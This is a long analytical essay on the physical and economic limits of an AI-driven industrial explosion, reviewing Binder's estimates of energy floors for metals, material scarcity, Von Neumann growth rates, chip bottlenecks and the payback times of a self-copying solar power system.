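Here ΔH is the energy the reaction absorbs and ΔS is the rise in entropy. Splitting a mole of aluminium oxide (102 grams) into metal and oxygen at 25 °C absorbs 1,676 kilojoules. The freed oxygen has more entropy than the solid it came from, so the reaction can take 93 kilojoules of that energy from its surroundings as heat. The other 1,583 kilojoules must come from work. The mole yields 54 grams of aluminium, so the minimum work is 29 megajoules per kilogram (MJ/kg). The same calculation gives 6.6 MJ/kg for iron.

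The minimum energy depends on where the process starts and ends. The US Department of Energy puts the minimum for turning pure iron oxide into molten iron at 8.6 MJ/kg, which includes heating and melting the iron. The minimum for melting scrap is only 1.3 MJ/kg. But recycling can't save a fast-growing economy much energy, because its old machines contain far less metal than the new ones it is building.

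Binder compared the Gibbs floors of 123 materials with their embodied energy, which is the energy that industry uses to make them. Most of the floors lie between a few and a few tens of MJ/kg, and 11 are negative. Iron and aluminium plants that follow the world's best practice use no more than about twice the floor, and decades of engineering have barely changed that ratio.

The theoretical minimum energy needed to make copper is negative, because most copper ore is sulphide and turning the sulphur into sulphuric acid releases more energy than freeing the metal takes. In practice, the energy goes into crushing rock, about 200 tonnes per tonne of copper. If crushing and grinding take 15 kilowatt-hours per tonne of rock, that is 11 MJ per kilogram of copper. The theoretical minimum for separating the copper from the rock is only about 0.3 MJ/kg, even if the copper atoms were scattered singly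 through it.

Producing titanium takes at least about 19 MJ/kg, but industry uses far more, and every attempt to replace the standard process has failed. That process has a higher minimum energy because it uses two atoms of magnesium to free each atom of titanium, and recovering the magnesium from its chloride takes at least 25 MJ per kilogram of titanium.

Published figures for embodied energy usually make the gap to the physical limit look larger than it is, because they count primary energy, the fuel burned to generate electricity. The US Department of Energy's figures imply that a typical American aluminium smelter used 54 MJ of electricity per kilogram in 2010, which is 1.9 times the Gibbs floor. A power station that turns a third of its fuel's energy into electricity would burn 163 MJ of fuel to supply it, or 5.6 times the floor. The extra factor of three is room for improvement in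 power stations, and an economy that runs on solar panels has already made that improvement. Including it under both energy and materials in a model would double-count it.

Smelters also get energy from carbon. They pass a current through molten salt containing dissolved aluminium oxide, and the freed oxygen burns the carbon electrodes. Burning the carbon supplies about 11 MJ per kg of aluminium and lowers the minimum for electricity to about 22 MJ/kg. According to *Recent Research in the Field of Smelting Cell Energy Balance*, about half of the energy supplied to cells escapes as heat. Leaving out the carbon can make a practical minimum appear to be below the physical limit. For example, the US Department of Energy's practical minimum for this step is 28.5 MJ/kg of electricity, which is slightly below the Gibbs floor for splitting the oxide without carbon.

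The table gives the energy use of three American industries and some of their main steps in 2010, in trillion Btu a year. The aluminium figures cover only metal for lightweight structures.

| Industry or step | Current typical | State of the art | Practical minimum | Thermodynamic minimum | Headroom (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 999 | 759 | 609 | 381 | 0.42 |
| – Blast furnaces | 337 | 329 | 281 | 250 | 0.13 |
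| – Hot rolling | 219 | 136 | 106 | 2 | about 2 |
| Aluminium | 49.6 | 36.6 | 25.3 | 11.7 | 0.63 |
| – Refining the ore | 9.2 | 6.2 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 1.3 |
| – Electrolysis | 24.9 | 19.3 | 13.1 | 9.9 | 0.40 |
| Chemicals | 3,222 | 2,456 | 1,235 | below zero | – |

The steps that extract metal from ore have the least headroom. Blast furnaces could save at most a quarter of their energy. Hot rolling has about 2 OOMs of headroom, because shaping steel takes very little energy and nearly all the rest goes into reheating it. The steel figures somewhat overstate what better technology could save, since American mills ran below capacity in 2010 and were less efficient than usual.

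For chemicals, the percentages in the US Department of Energy's study imply a thermodynamic minimum of about −750 trillion Btu, because many of the reactions release energy. A ratio to a negative number can't be expressed in OOMs, so only the practical minimum is usable, and current energy use is 0.42 OOMs above it. The study leaves out the oil and gas that become part of the product.

Most forecasts require an average over the materials in a particular machine. For the solar power system that Binder designed for fast copying, current embodied energy is three to four times the combined Gibbs floor, a gap of 0.5 to 0.6 OOMs. A larger reduction would require using less material.

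### Performance in use

Pulling a perfect crystal apart means stretching all the bonds across a plane at once. Bonds soften as they stretch and fail when stretched by roughly 10 to 20%, so a material's theoretical strength is around a tenth of its stiffness. Stiffness is the stress that would double the material's length if stretch stayed proportional to stress. Steel has a stiffness of 200 gigapascals (GPa), so its limit is about 20 GPa. Graphite and carbon nanotubes, which are rolled-up sheets of carbon atoms, have a stiffness of about 1,000 GPa along the sheet and a limit of about 100 GPa.

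The table uses rounded values for the best products. The fibres are strong only along their length.

| Property | Limit | Best bulk product | Ratio | Headroom (OOMs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of steel | 20 GPa | 4 GPa (wire) | 5 | 0.7 |
| Strength of carbon fibre | 100 GPa | 8 GPa | 12 | 1.1 |
| Strength of nanotube fibre | 100 GPa | 8 GPa | 12 | 1.1 |
| Conductivity of metals at room temperature, in millions of siemens per metre | 63 (silver) | 58 (copper) | 1.1 | 0.04 |
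| Battery energy, in watt-hours per kilogram | 5,200 | 500 | 10 | 1.0 |

Defects explain most of the gap in strength. Metal crystals contain dislocations, lines where a plane of atoms ends partway through. A dislocation lets one layer of atoms slide over the next a row at a time, which takes much less force than moving the whole layer at once. Steelmakers strengthen wire by filling it with obstacles to this movement. Iron whiskers, crystals a few micrometres thick with almost no dislocations, reached strengths of about 13 GPa in the 1950s, so the limit of 20 GPa is credible.

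Carbon fibres fail at cracks instead. A crack of length 2a concentrates stress at its tips, and a brittle material breaks at a stress of

σ = √(2Eγ / πa)

Here E is the stiffness and γ the energy needed to create a square metre of new surface. For a fibre with a stiffness of 315 GPa and γ of about 5 joules per square metre, a crack only 30 nanometres long reduces the strength to 8 GPa. A longer fibre is weaker because it is more likely to contain a bad flaw. Nanotube fibres also lose strength because their tubes are short and only weakly attached to each other, so the tubes slip apart before they break.

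Flaws like these come from manufacturing rather than thermodynamics, and in principle better manufacturing could remove most of them. In copper at room temperature, heat alone would leave fewer than one atomic site in 10¹⁶ empty. The ideal strength is therefore a reasonable ceiling for a distant forecast, but a poor one for existing methods.

The choice of measure matters as much here as it did for lamps. Carbon is much lighter than steel, so per kilogram the ideal carbon fibre is about 700 times as strong as ordinary structural steel (2.9 OOMs). But many machine parts, such as a robot's arm that must not bend under load, need stiffness more than strength. Per kilogram, the ideal fibre is only about 18 times as stiff as steel (1.3 OOMs), and defects have much less effect on stiffness than on strength.

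Ordinary electrical conductors have almost no room for improvement. At room temperature, atomic vibrations scatter electrons in refined copper far more than impurities do, so purer copper would hardly help. Superconductors have no resistance, but all known ones that work at normal pressure must be cooled below −100 °C. Designers can gain more in conductance per kilogram, where aluminium is twice as good as copper and sodium about three times as good. Utilities laid some sodium cables in the 1960s, but sodium melts easily and reacts with water.

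The limit on how much energy a battery can store per kilogram comes from the same Gibbs energies as the floors for metals. Lithium combining with oxygen releases 561 kilojoules for every 30 grams of lithium oxide, or 5,200 watt-hours per kilogram. A few reactions release more, but only slightly. The best lithium cells store about 500 watt-hours per kilogram, partly because the casing, electrolyte and metal contacts add weight without storing energy. Needles that can short-circuit the cell also tend to grow from defects on the surface of lithium metal, so most lithium batteries store the lithium inside graphite, which adds weight.

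Binder points out that chemical bonds limit batteries in another way. The bonds that store energy are about as strong as those that manufacturers must break to make the materials, so making a battery usually takes much more energy than it can hold on a single charge. Storing energy in a material that needs little processing can reduce the energy needed. Binder's design uses iron ore, but still takes 3.8 MJ to make for each MJ it can deliver per charge. At the Gibbs floor, it would take 1.1 MJ.

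### Whether there is enough of each element

Binder also calculated how much of each element his solar power system would need at four sizes. The smallest, 18 TW, would match current world energy use, and the largest, 6 petawatts (PW), would cover all land with panels. The table shows the amounts needed, in millions of tonnes, for the elements most likely to run short.

| Element | 18 TW | 100 TW | 1 PW | 6 PW | Reserves | Mined per year |
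|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caesium | 0.06 | 0.31 | 3.1 | 18.3 | under 0.19 | no data |
| Iodine | 1.6 | 9.1 | 90.8 | 541 | over 6.3 | 0.034 |
| Tin | 0.22 | 1.2 | 12.4 | 73.9 | over 6.0 | 0.29 |
| Nickel | 4.7 | 25.9 | 259 | 1,546 | 140 | 3.7 |
| Copper | 15.9 | 88.4 | 884 | 5,269 | 980 | 23 |

Demand for caesium and iodine would exceed reserves before the system reached 100 TW, and demand for tin would do so before 1 PW. Binder concludes that copper would begin to run short only once panels covered most of the land, and that other elements are abundant. Nickel doesn't fit that conclusion, because the system would need nearly twice the nickel reserves at 1 PW, and at 6 PW more than four times the 350 million tonnes that Binder lists as a minimum for all known resources. The nickel is used in the batteries, so a very large system would need a different type of battery.

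Reserves are a poor guide to how much of an element exists. The US Geological Survey (2026) treats them as a working inventory, and their size depends on prices, demand, taxes and the cost of drilling. Companies have little reason to look for ore they won't mine for decades. World copper reserves were about 280 million tonnes in 1970. Miners have since extracted more than twice that, yet reserves have grown to 980 million tonnes.

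Resources also include deposits nobody can yet mine at a profit. *Copper* (Flanagan, 2026) gives 1.5 billion tonnes of identified copper, the figure in Binder's table, and another 3.5 billion that geologists expect to find. The total of 5 billion nearly covers the 5.3 billion needed for 6 PW.

At an average of 28 parts per million, the top kilometre of the Earth's crust on land holds about 11 trillion tonnes of copper, over 10,000 times the reserves. Most of it is impractical to extract. In ores with more than about 0.1% copper, the metal forms separate mineral grains that mills can sort from the rest of the rock. Below that, single copper atoms sit inside ordinary rock minerals, which must be broken down chemically to extract the copper, taking an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Iron and aluminium don't have this barrier because they are major ingredients of common rock.

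Seawater is another large source of iodine. The oceans contain about 90 billion tonnes, according to USGS's *Iodine* (2026), but each tonne is spread through 17 million tonnes of water. Lifting the water by one metre takes 160 MJ per kilogram of iodine. Binder's totals imply about 2.4 grams of iodine per square metre of panel, so each metre of lifting would add about 9% to the energy needed to make a panel. Seawater could supply the iodine without making the design unworkable, but only if the extraction plants hardly pumped the water.

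The rate of mining may become a constraint before the size of the deposits does. At the 2025 rate, mines would take 47 years to produce the iodine for 18 TW, even though reserves are four times larger than the amount needed. Caesium mining is even smaller. Tuck (2026), in *Cesium*, estimates that American users consume no more than a few tonnes of caesium chemicals a year, while the 18 TW system would need 60,000 tonnes of the element. Building the system in a few years would first require expanding both industries many times over.

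Substitution is usually easier than finding more of a scarce element. Aluminium can replace copper in power cables and electrical equipment, as Flanagan notes. An aluminium cable needs 1.6 times the cross-section of a copper one but weighs half as much, and Binder estimates that motors wound with aluminium are about 1.3 times larger. Rubidium can replace caesium in many uses, but Tuck warns that rubidium is no easier to obtain. A better option is to use solar cells without caesium, such as silicon cells, which also need no iodine. In *Tin*, Friedline (2026) lists substitutes for tin in cans, solder and bronze, and describes the world's tin resources as extensive without giving a total.

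A commenter on Binder's series calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy. That is about right. Common rock contains roughly 1.5 parts of gold per billion, so producing the 3,300 tonnes mined each year would require 2.2 trillion tonnes of rock. Silver would add about 0.7 trillion tonnes of rock, based on the 35,700 tonnes of silver the world used in 2025 (USGS, *Silver*, 2026). At $40 per tonne of rock, the cost would be around $115 trillion a year, roughly the size of the world economy.

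A larger economy probably wouldn't need these metals in proportion to its size, though that cost would be a serious obstacle if it did. Binder's solar power system contains neither gold nor silver, and electronics accounts for less than a tenth of the world's gold demand. Solar manufacturers already economise on silver, whose price rose from $29 to nearly $54 an ounce during 2025. USGS reports that they used less of it per panel.

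Some substitutes perform much worse, however. The strongest permanent magnets contain rare-earth metals, and ferrite magnets, which need none, store only about a tenth as much magnetic energy in the same volume. One type of electrolyser, a machine that makes hydrogen from water, needs about 400 kilograms of iridium per gigawatt. The world produces only 7 or 8 tonnes a year, enough for about 19 gigawatts. This shortage doesn't limit hydrogen production as a whole, because another type of electrolyser needs no iridium. Rare-earth magnets could be harder to replace in robots, which need compact and powerful motors.

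## How fast today's factories could copy themselves

The limits on energy, computing and materials cap how large an automated economy could become. How quickly it grows depends on how long its factories, mines, power stations and robots take to build another set of themselves. Most published estimates put this doubling time between nine months and two years, assuming that AI and robots do all the work but production methods stay as they are.

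### Two quick estimates

*The industrial explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, May 2025) starts by comparing what factories produce with what they are worth. In 2022, American manufacturers added $2.6 trillion of value using $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment. If all of that value took the form of new factories, matching the existing stock would take about two years. New factories would start producing before the two years were up, which shortens the doubling time to 1.4 years. If a tenth of the capital wears out each year, the doubling time rises to 1.8 years.

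Davidson and Hadshar make several corrections of their own. Complex factories often take more than a year to build. About half the cost of new capital is human labour, which robots would replace cheaply but not for free. But automated factories could run day and night, and better management by AI might cut the doubling time by a factor of 2 to 4. They conclude that the doubling time would be about a year or less.

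The allowance of a factor of 2 to 4 for better management looks generous, because it would require AI to run factories far better than the best human managers do. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder uses American data in which a plant at the 90th percentile produces roughly 50% more per unit of input than the average plant. Only about a third of the spread comes from things AI could plausibly fix, such as management practices and worker education. Bringing every plant up to the 90th percentile in those areas would add little more than 10% to output.

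Davidson and Hadshar also estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive per hour would do $240,000 worth of work a year, so a robot that costs $100,000 would pay for itself in five months.

But that price holds only if the manufacturer can spread the cost of its factory over many years, perhaps ten. If the number of robots doubled every two years, each factory would have to earn back its cost in two years, making this part of the price five times higher. Even if the factory accounted for the whole $100,000, the robot would repay the resulting $500,000 in 25 months. Building factories unusually fast would also add costs. Davidson and Hadshar therefore raise the estimate to one or two years, then lower it to about one because AI would replace the engineers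 and managers whose pay is included in the robot's price.

Their main text puts the initial doubling time on the order of a year, but their appendix concludes with "a few years". The longer figure fits past experience better. Solar panels, smartphones and electric cars each doubled in number about every two years when demand was strong, and the world's stock of robots most recently took six years to double.

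### The input-output method

Both estimates leave out the mines, power stations and builders that factories depend on, which would have to grow too. Economists track these connections with input-output tables, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. The tables record how much each industry buys from every other, such as the dollars of steel that go into each dollar of cars. In a 1937 paper, John von Neumann worked out the fastest that an economy of interdependent industries can grow if it reinvests all its output. This is now called the Von Neumann growth rate.

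A small invented example shows how to calculate it. An economy has two industries, which make machines and materials.

- Making $1 of machines uses up $0.40 of materials.
- Making $1 of materials uses up $0.20 of materials.
- To make $1 of output a year, a machine factory needs $0.50 of machines and a materials plant needs $1.50.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

Suppose the economy makes $1 of machines a year. Its output of materials, y, has to cover what goes into the machines and what goes into making more materials. That means y = 0.4 + 0.2y, so y = $0.50. The two industries then need 0.5 × 1 + 1.5 × 0.5 = $1.25 of machines. Of the $1 of new machines, $0.125 replaces worn-out ones and $0.875 adds to the stock. The economy grows at 0.875 / 1.25 = 0.7 a year and doubles in ln 2 / 0.7, or about one year.

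Looking only at the machine factories would give a much faster rate. They add $0.60 of value a year with $0.50 of machines, which suggests a growth rate of 1.2 a year before wear. Materials plants slow the growth of the whole economy because they need three times as much capital per dollar of output.

In Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder does the same calculation for 398 American industries, using tables for 2017. Let x be the list of their yearly outputs. The matrix A gives the goods each industry uses up per dollar of output, D the goods that replace its worn-out capital, and B the capital it needs. If every industry grows at the same rate g, then

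(I − A − D) x = g B x

The left side is what remains of each product after current use and repairs, and the right side is the new capital needed to grow at rate g. Only one value of g lets every industry have positive output, and the same solution gives the mix of industries that achieves it.

Binder treats robots and computing as two extra industries. He assumes that a robot body costs $30,000 and, because it works nearly all the time, does the work of about four people. He uses Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a human brain. On that estimate, an eight-chip server can replace about 130 workers and costs $425,000, including its share of the data centre.

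The table gives the growth rates per year. "Emergency" means that plants run around the clock, as in wartime, with normal stops for maintenance.

| Use of factories | Free labour | Central robot and computing costs | Costs ten times higher | Doubling time at central costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.33 | 1.2 years |
| Full capacity in existing shifts | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.97 years |
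| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.88 years |
| All 168 hours a week, no stops | 1.38 | 1.26 | 0.69 | 0.55 years |

Most of Binder's further tests use the central emergency case, 0.788 a year before rounding, as their baseline. He expects an automated economy to fall between the last two rows. Robots and data centres make up only about 2% of output in the fastest-growing economy, so their cost matters less than how many hours the factories run. But a tenfold increase in cost slows growth considerably. A price of $300,000 for a robot is not absurd, since Binder says current humanoids cost in the low hundreds of thousands of dollars.

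The result doesn't depend heavily on using American data. With coarser tables, Binder gets 0.54 both for the United States and as the average for 16 rich countries, which range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. He leaves out Britain because of a problem in its capital data, and Ireland because multinationals shift profits there, which inflates its measured output.

### Ore, fuel, delays and consumption

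Binder then changes one assumption at a time. All the rates below are for emergency use of factories.

| Change | Growth rate per year | Doubling time (months) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 11 |
| Copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining need ten times the capital | 0.77 | 11 |
| All mining, oil and gas need twice the capital | 0.70 | 12 |
| All mining, oil and gas need ten times the capital | 0.32 | 26 |
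| Nuclear power replaces fossil fuels, at 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 |
| Solar power with four hours of batteries replaces fossil fuels, at 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 |
| New equipment waits 0.1 years and new structures 0.5 years | 0.66 | 13 |
| New equipment waits 0.5 years and new structures 2 years | 0.46 | 18 |

Poorer metal ores would hardly slow growth. Binder estimates that if the economy were ten times larger, copper mines would need about 3.3 times as much capital per tonne and iron mines at most 1.4 times. He expects smaller increases over the first several doublings, which would lower the growth rate by only about 0.02.

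Oil is a bigger problem. People have extracted about 1,570 billion barrels, and about 1,500 billion remain. Building a second copy of the world's capital would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, so there isn't enough oil for two doublings by current methods. Gas and coal would last longer, but burning them on that scale would do great damage to the climate.

Electrification therefore affects the forecast more than ore does. The solar figure is also too high for factories that run all night, because four hours of storage can't power them until morning. Adding batteries or stopping the factories at sunset would slow growth further.

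Construction delays do more harm the faster the economy would otherwise grow. If new capital takes a time T to start working, a growth rate of g₀ without delays falls to the g that solves

g = g₀ e^(−gT)

A half-year delay cuts a rate of 0.79 to 0.59, a loss of a quarter, and a rate twice as high, 1.58, to 0.97, a loss of almost two fifths. The relevant delay is shorter than the construction time, because builders don't commit all the materials on the first day. Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, which implies an average delay of about three months.

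Binder combines these effects, using twice the capital for mining and fuel and delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures. The resulting growth rate is 0.59 a year for emergency use (a doubling time of 14 months) and 0.95 a year for factories that never stop (9 months). Both figures still assume that nobody consumes anything.

Economists often use the Ramsey model to estimate how much a society would choose to consume. In this model, output grows at (g − ρ) / θ, where g is the growth rate if nothing were consumed, ρ measures how much people discount the future, and θ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. Setting ρ to 0.1 and θ to 1.5 lowers a growth rate of 0.95 to 0.57, which matches Binder's result. The same values lower his rate for emergency use to 0.32, a doubling time of 2.2 years.

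Nobody knows whether people would save in this way when growth is so fast. Binder argues that competition would keep reinvestment high. If two countries start with equal production and can each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvests everything while the other reinvests half, the first has twice the production of the second after two years. This argument applies best to military rivals. Voters in a peaceful democracy might well prefer to consume more now.

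### From today's economy to the fastest-growing one

The Von Neumann growth rate applies only to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery is 17% of output, compared with 1.1% in the United States today, and construction is nearly 20% instead of 4.7%. The first doubling would therefore take longer than later ones.

Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* begins with a simple model of this transition. Investors put a share s of existing output Y into an automated sector every year, and the sector reinvests everything it makes. Its capital K then grows according to dK/dt = gK + sY. If it needs k dollars of capital per dollar of yearly output, it matches the old economy after

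t = (1/g) ln(1 + gk/s)

Because s is inside a logarithm, the size of the initial investment matters surprisingly little. Binder gets about five years if investors put in 13% of GDP and about twelve if they put in 0.1%.

He then models 71 industries separately while keeping everyone's consumption at its present level. He measures progress by the output of utilities, mainly electricity, because every industry needs energy and this sector is slow to expand. With emergency use of factories and no construction delays, utility output doubles in 2.4 years, quadruples in 3.8 and grows eightfold in 4.9. At current factory use, the first doubling takes 4.3 years.

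Delays and extra consumption lengthen the transition. If people reinvest at most half of output and new capital takes half a year to start working, the first doubling takes 4.3 years and the second takes another 2.3. If they reinvest 30% and the delay is one year, the first doubling takes 6.7 years. Tearing down surplus buildings for their materials would save at most a few months, since most of them are homes or are still in use.

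A growth model that applies a one-year doubling time from the first day of automation will therefore run several years ahead of Binder's own results. His early growth may also be too fast, because he begins with a mature automated economy and leaves out the time investors need to react. However, firms would probably have built many robots and machine factories before full automation, which would make early growth faster.

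### Faster methods that already exist

Firms chose today's production methods when labour was expensive and capital was cheap. In an automated economy, labour would be cheap and capital expensive. In Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder asks how fast such an economy could grow without new inventions, by switching to other methods that firms use now or used in the past.

The best-supported gain comes from removing what factories provide only for people, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. This raises the rate from 0.68 to 0.88 a year, with construction delays included but shorter than today's. Better management, cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and a shift from machinery to labour would raise it further, to between 1.28 and 1.41, but the evidence for these is much weaker. The upper figure relies on estimates by the AI model Claude of how much cheaper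 each kind of equipment could be, and Binder notes that no measurements support them.

He finds that old production methods could separately make growth faster. The Von Neumann growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947 because industry replaced workers with machines. A steel mill with fifty workers and little machinery was uncompetitive when labor was expensive, but it may be the better choice when robots can do the work cheaply and capital is scarce.

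Binder found 97 products similar enough across the decades to compare. For each, a computer program chose the best method from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017. He gets 1.12 a year when he uses only goods he could compare in physical units, such as tonnes or kilowatt-hours, and removes what exists only for people. He gets 1.69 to 1.84 when he uses all 97 products and adds better management and cheaper equipment.

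His central range for existing and historical methods is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, which means doubling every four to eight months. The lower half of that range has much better support. He did not recalculate the effects of ore depletion for the new mix of methods. The rates also assume that AI shortens construction to the fastest times anyone has demonstrated.

### Whether chips would run short first

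Every robot needs chips to control it, and chip production may be unusually hard to speed up. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns. Only the Dutch firm ASML makes these machines. In a March 2026 interview, Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis predicted that ASML would be the main constraint on AI computing by 2030.

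*Semiconductor Supply Chain Bottlenecks*, a set of notes on the interview, puts ASML's output at about 70 EUV machines a year, rising to about 100 by 2030. At that pace, yearly output doubles in about eight years. Making a gigawatt of AI chips takes 3.5 of these machines, so the roughly 700 that should exist by 2030 could support 200 gigawatts.

A commenter on Binder's series argued that doubling leading-edge chip production every year might be the hardest part of an industrial explosion, because the industry is very complex and has long lead times, so extra money may not speed it up much. Binder (commenting as djbinder) replied that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, even on pessimistic assumptions about their cost. He added that if chip factories take longer to build, the economy can start building more of them earlier. He admitted that he had not studied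 the question in detail and that a bottleneck might be hidden inside a larger sector of his model.

His data make that quite likely. The capital figures cover only about 70 broad industries, so the model gives a leading-edge chip plant the same capital needs per dollar of output as an average electronics factory. The method also assumes that doubling an industry's inputs doubles its output, which may not hold for a machine that only one company knows how to make.

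The amount of computing each robot needs matters even more. At Carlsmith's central estimate, an eight-chip server of the H100 generation, which uses about 12 kilowatts, could control 30 robots working around the clock. Binder expects hundreds of millions of robots by the eighth year of the transition. Three hundred million robots would need 10 million servers and about 120 gigawatts, which is within Patel's 200 gigawatts. If each robot needed 100 times as much computing, at the top of Carlsmith's range, the same number of robots would need 12,000 gigawatts.

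So chips probably wouldn't stop the first few doublings if robots can run on roughly as much computing as Carlsmith thinks a brain needs, though office work and AI research would compete for the same chips. If robots need ten times more, chips would probably run short first. djbinder accepts that a thousandfold increase in computing costs could slow growth a lot, but expects the slowdown to be temporary because the cost of running AI keeps falling. Manufacturers could also use older kinds of chip, which don't need EUV machines but use more electricity per operation.

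### What the rates leave out

The Von Neumann growth rate is how fast an economy could grow if everyone who controlled its output wanted growth. A reader who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is "possible, but say very little about its likelihood". The criticism is fair because the input-output tables contain no information about when AI will be able to run a mine, whether governments will allow it, or how much output people will choose to reinvest.

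Binder also argues that an explosion would be hard to prevent. If one country banned the robots, another could build them and soon have a far larger industrial base. He expects that a few tasks only humans can do would not hold growth back for long. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could take it over, and production could grow twentyfold before labour ran short. But that works only if the displaced workers can do the remaining task, and some tasks, such as servicing EUV machines, take years to learn.

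## How fast factories could copy themselves at the physical limits

With existing production methods, an automated economy could double roughly once a year. In Part 4 of his series, published in June 2026, Binder asks how much faster the energy industry could grow after decades of further engineering. He designs a solar power system for robots to copy as quickly as possible, adds up the energy needed to make its parts, and calculates how long the system must run to generate that much energy. A system with batteries and a 1,000-kilometre power line would take about ten days. Once he includes the factories that make the parts, the system could double in about two weeks.

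### Why one industry can limit the whole economy

The limit that payback time sets for solar panels applies to every industry, since steel mills contain steel and machine tools are made with machine tools. An industry's payback time τ is how long it must run to make enough of its own product to build a copy of itself, including what its suppliers use for that copy. Growing at a rate g takes a share gτ of the industry's output. That share can't exceed 1, so the doubling time can't be shorter than τ ln 2. In an economy where all industries grow at the same rate, the one with the longest payback time sets the tightest limit of this kind.

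Binder calculates payback times from the same 2017 American input-output tables, assuming emergency use of factories and no offices or other facilities for human staff. The table converts his results into the shortest doubling time each industry would allow if everything else were free. The last column describes an economy that runs on electricity from today's large solar farms.

| Industry | 2017 technology | Electricity from solar farms |
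|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas extraction | 28 days | 3 days |
| Electricity generation | 21 days | 13 months |
| Machine tools | 20 days | 20 days |
| Iron and steel | 13 days | 13 days |
| Computing | 7 days | 7 days |
| Whole economy | 7 months | 17 months |

An energy industry has the longest payback time in both columns. The whole solar economy takes 17 months to double, and electricity generation alone sets a minimum of 13. Binder later gave a slightly longer doubling time, closer to two years than one, for an economy that replaces fossil fuels at today's costs.

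Energy is a much looser limit with fossil fuels. Oil and gas extraction alone would allow doubling in 28 days, but the whole economy takes 7.2 months because it also has to make machines, buildings and metals, which are free in the single-industry calculation. If all energy were free, the doubling time would fall only to 5.5 months. To double in weeks, an economy would need a fast way to expand its power supply and much faster ways to make everything else.

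### A solar farm that lasts one year

Fossil fuels and nuclear power could also have payback times of days to weeks at the physical limits. Binder chose solar power because fossil fuels are finite and damage the climate, while nuclear plants are large and slow to build.

Manufacturers design today's panels to last about 25 years, and most of a panel's mass protects it from the weather. In a fleet that doubles every few weeks, almost all the panels are new, so making them last longer than a year adds almost nothing to the fleet's output. Binder therefore designs every part to last one year and to use as little material as possible.

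His panel is a plastic film less than a tenth of a millimetre thick, unrolled across the ground and held down with steel staples. It weighs 100 grams per square metre, about a hundredth as much as an ordinary glass-fronted panel. The film is a tandem cell with two layers of perovskite, a type of crystal that absorbs light so strongly that each layer needs to be only half a micrometre thick.

Making a square metre of this film takes 4.08 megajoules (MJ). About half of that goes into the plastic, and most of the rest into thin coatings of aluminium oxide that keep out moisture. The panel delivers 40 watts on average, so it generates that much energy in 102,000 seconds, or 28 hours.

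Copper cables carry the current to a converter in the middle of each hectare, which raises the voltage for long-distance transmission. The cables and converter take another 1.9 MJ per square metre to make, which adds about half a day to the payback time. Engineers would normally choose silicon carbide switches for the converter, but silicon carbide crystals grow too slowly for an industry that doubles in weeks. Binder uses silicon instead, which makes the converter heavier. A bare aluminium line on steel towers then carries the power to the factories.

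Binder adds iron-air batteries to supply power at night, with room for about 12 hours of output. They charge by turning iron ore into metallic iron and discharge by letting the iron react with air. They return only about 55% of the electricity put into them, compared with 85–90% for lithium-ion batteries, but lithium-ion needs roughly ten times as much material for the same storage.

More than a third of the energy needed to make an iron-air battery goes into its first charge. Turning ore into metal takes three electrons per iron atom, but discharging the battery releases only two, so it doesn't recover the energy used for the third.

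The table gives the payback time of the complete system, first with the energy that industry now uses to make each material and then with the thermodynamic minimum (the Gibbs floor).

| Design | Payback with current processes (days) | Payback at the Gibbs floor (days) |
|---|---|---|
| No storage, factories beside the panels | 1.7 | 0.4 |
| Storage, factories beside the panels | 4.3 | 1.2 |
| No storage, 1,000 km line | 12.3 | 4.3 |
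| Storage, 1,000 km line | 10.4 | 3.4 |

In the last design, the panels account for 1.8 days of the 10.4-day payback time and the batteries for 2.0. Nearly all of the rest comes from the power line, so moving the factories closer to the panels would help more than improving the panels. With a 3,000-kilometre line, the payback time rises to 28 days.

Batteries lengthen the payback time when the factories are beside the panels, but shorten it when the factories are 1,000 km away. The losses in a power line grow with the square of the current. Without batteries, the current peaks at noon and stops at night. If it follows half a sine wave during the day, the average of its square is π²/4, or about 2.5, times the square of its average. The line then needs about 2.5 times as much aluminium to keep losses as low as with a steady current. Batteries let the line carry a steady current, and making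 the aluminium this saves would take more energy than making the batteries.

### Adding the factories

These payback times include the energy that goes into the materials, but not the energy needed to build smelters, workshops and vehicles. That energy matters more when growth is fast, because most smelters in an industry that doubles every two weeks have only just started working. Fast growth raises the share of a robot's price that pays for its factory in the same way.

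Suppose a machine took M joules to build and makes n units a day, each of which takes e joules to make directly. If the stock of machines grows at a rate g, every existing machine needs gM joules of new machines beside it each day. Spreading that energy over n units brings the total per unit to

e + gM/n = e(1 + gb), where b = M/(ne)

Here b is the machine's breakeven time, the time until as much energy has gone into its products as went into building it. Each step in making the solar system directly adds some number of days to the payback time, and including the factories for that step multiplies those days by 1 + gb. The total payback time is therefore T + gS, where T is the payback time without factories and S is the sum, over all steps, of each step's direct days times its breakeven time.

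Binder estimates breakeven times for 36 processes. The table shows five of them for the 1,000 km design with storage. He calculated the last column before rounding the other two.

| Process | Direct energy (days) | Breakeven time (days) | Contribution to S (days²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aluminium smelting | 2.97 | 16 | 46 |
| Making transmission towers | 0.37 | 78 | 29 |
| Making silicon switches | 0.12 | 151 | 17 |
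| Copper smelting and refining | 0.38 | 21 | 8 |
| Installation machines | 0.03 | 242 | 6 |
| All other processes | 6.5 | – | 48 |
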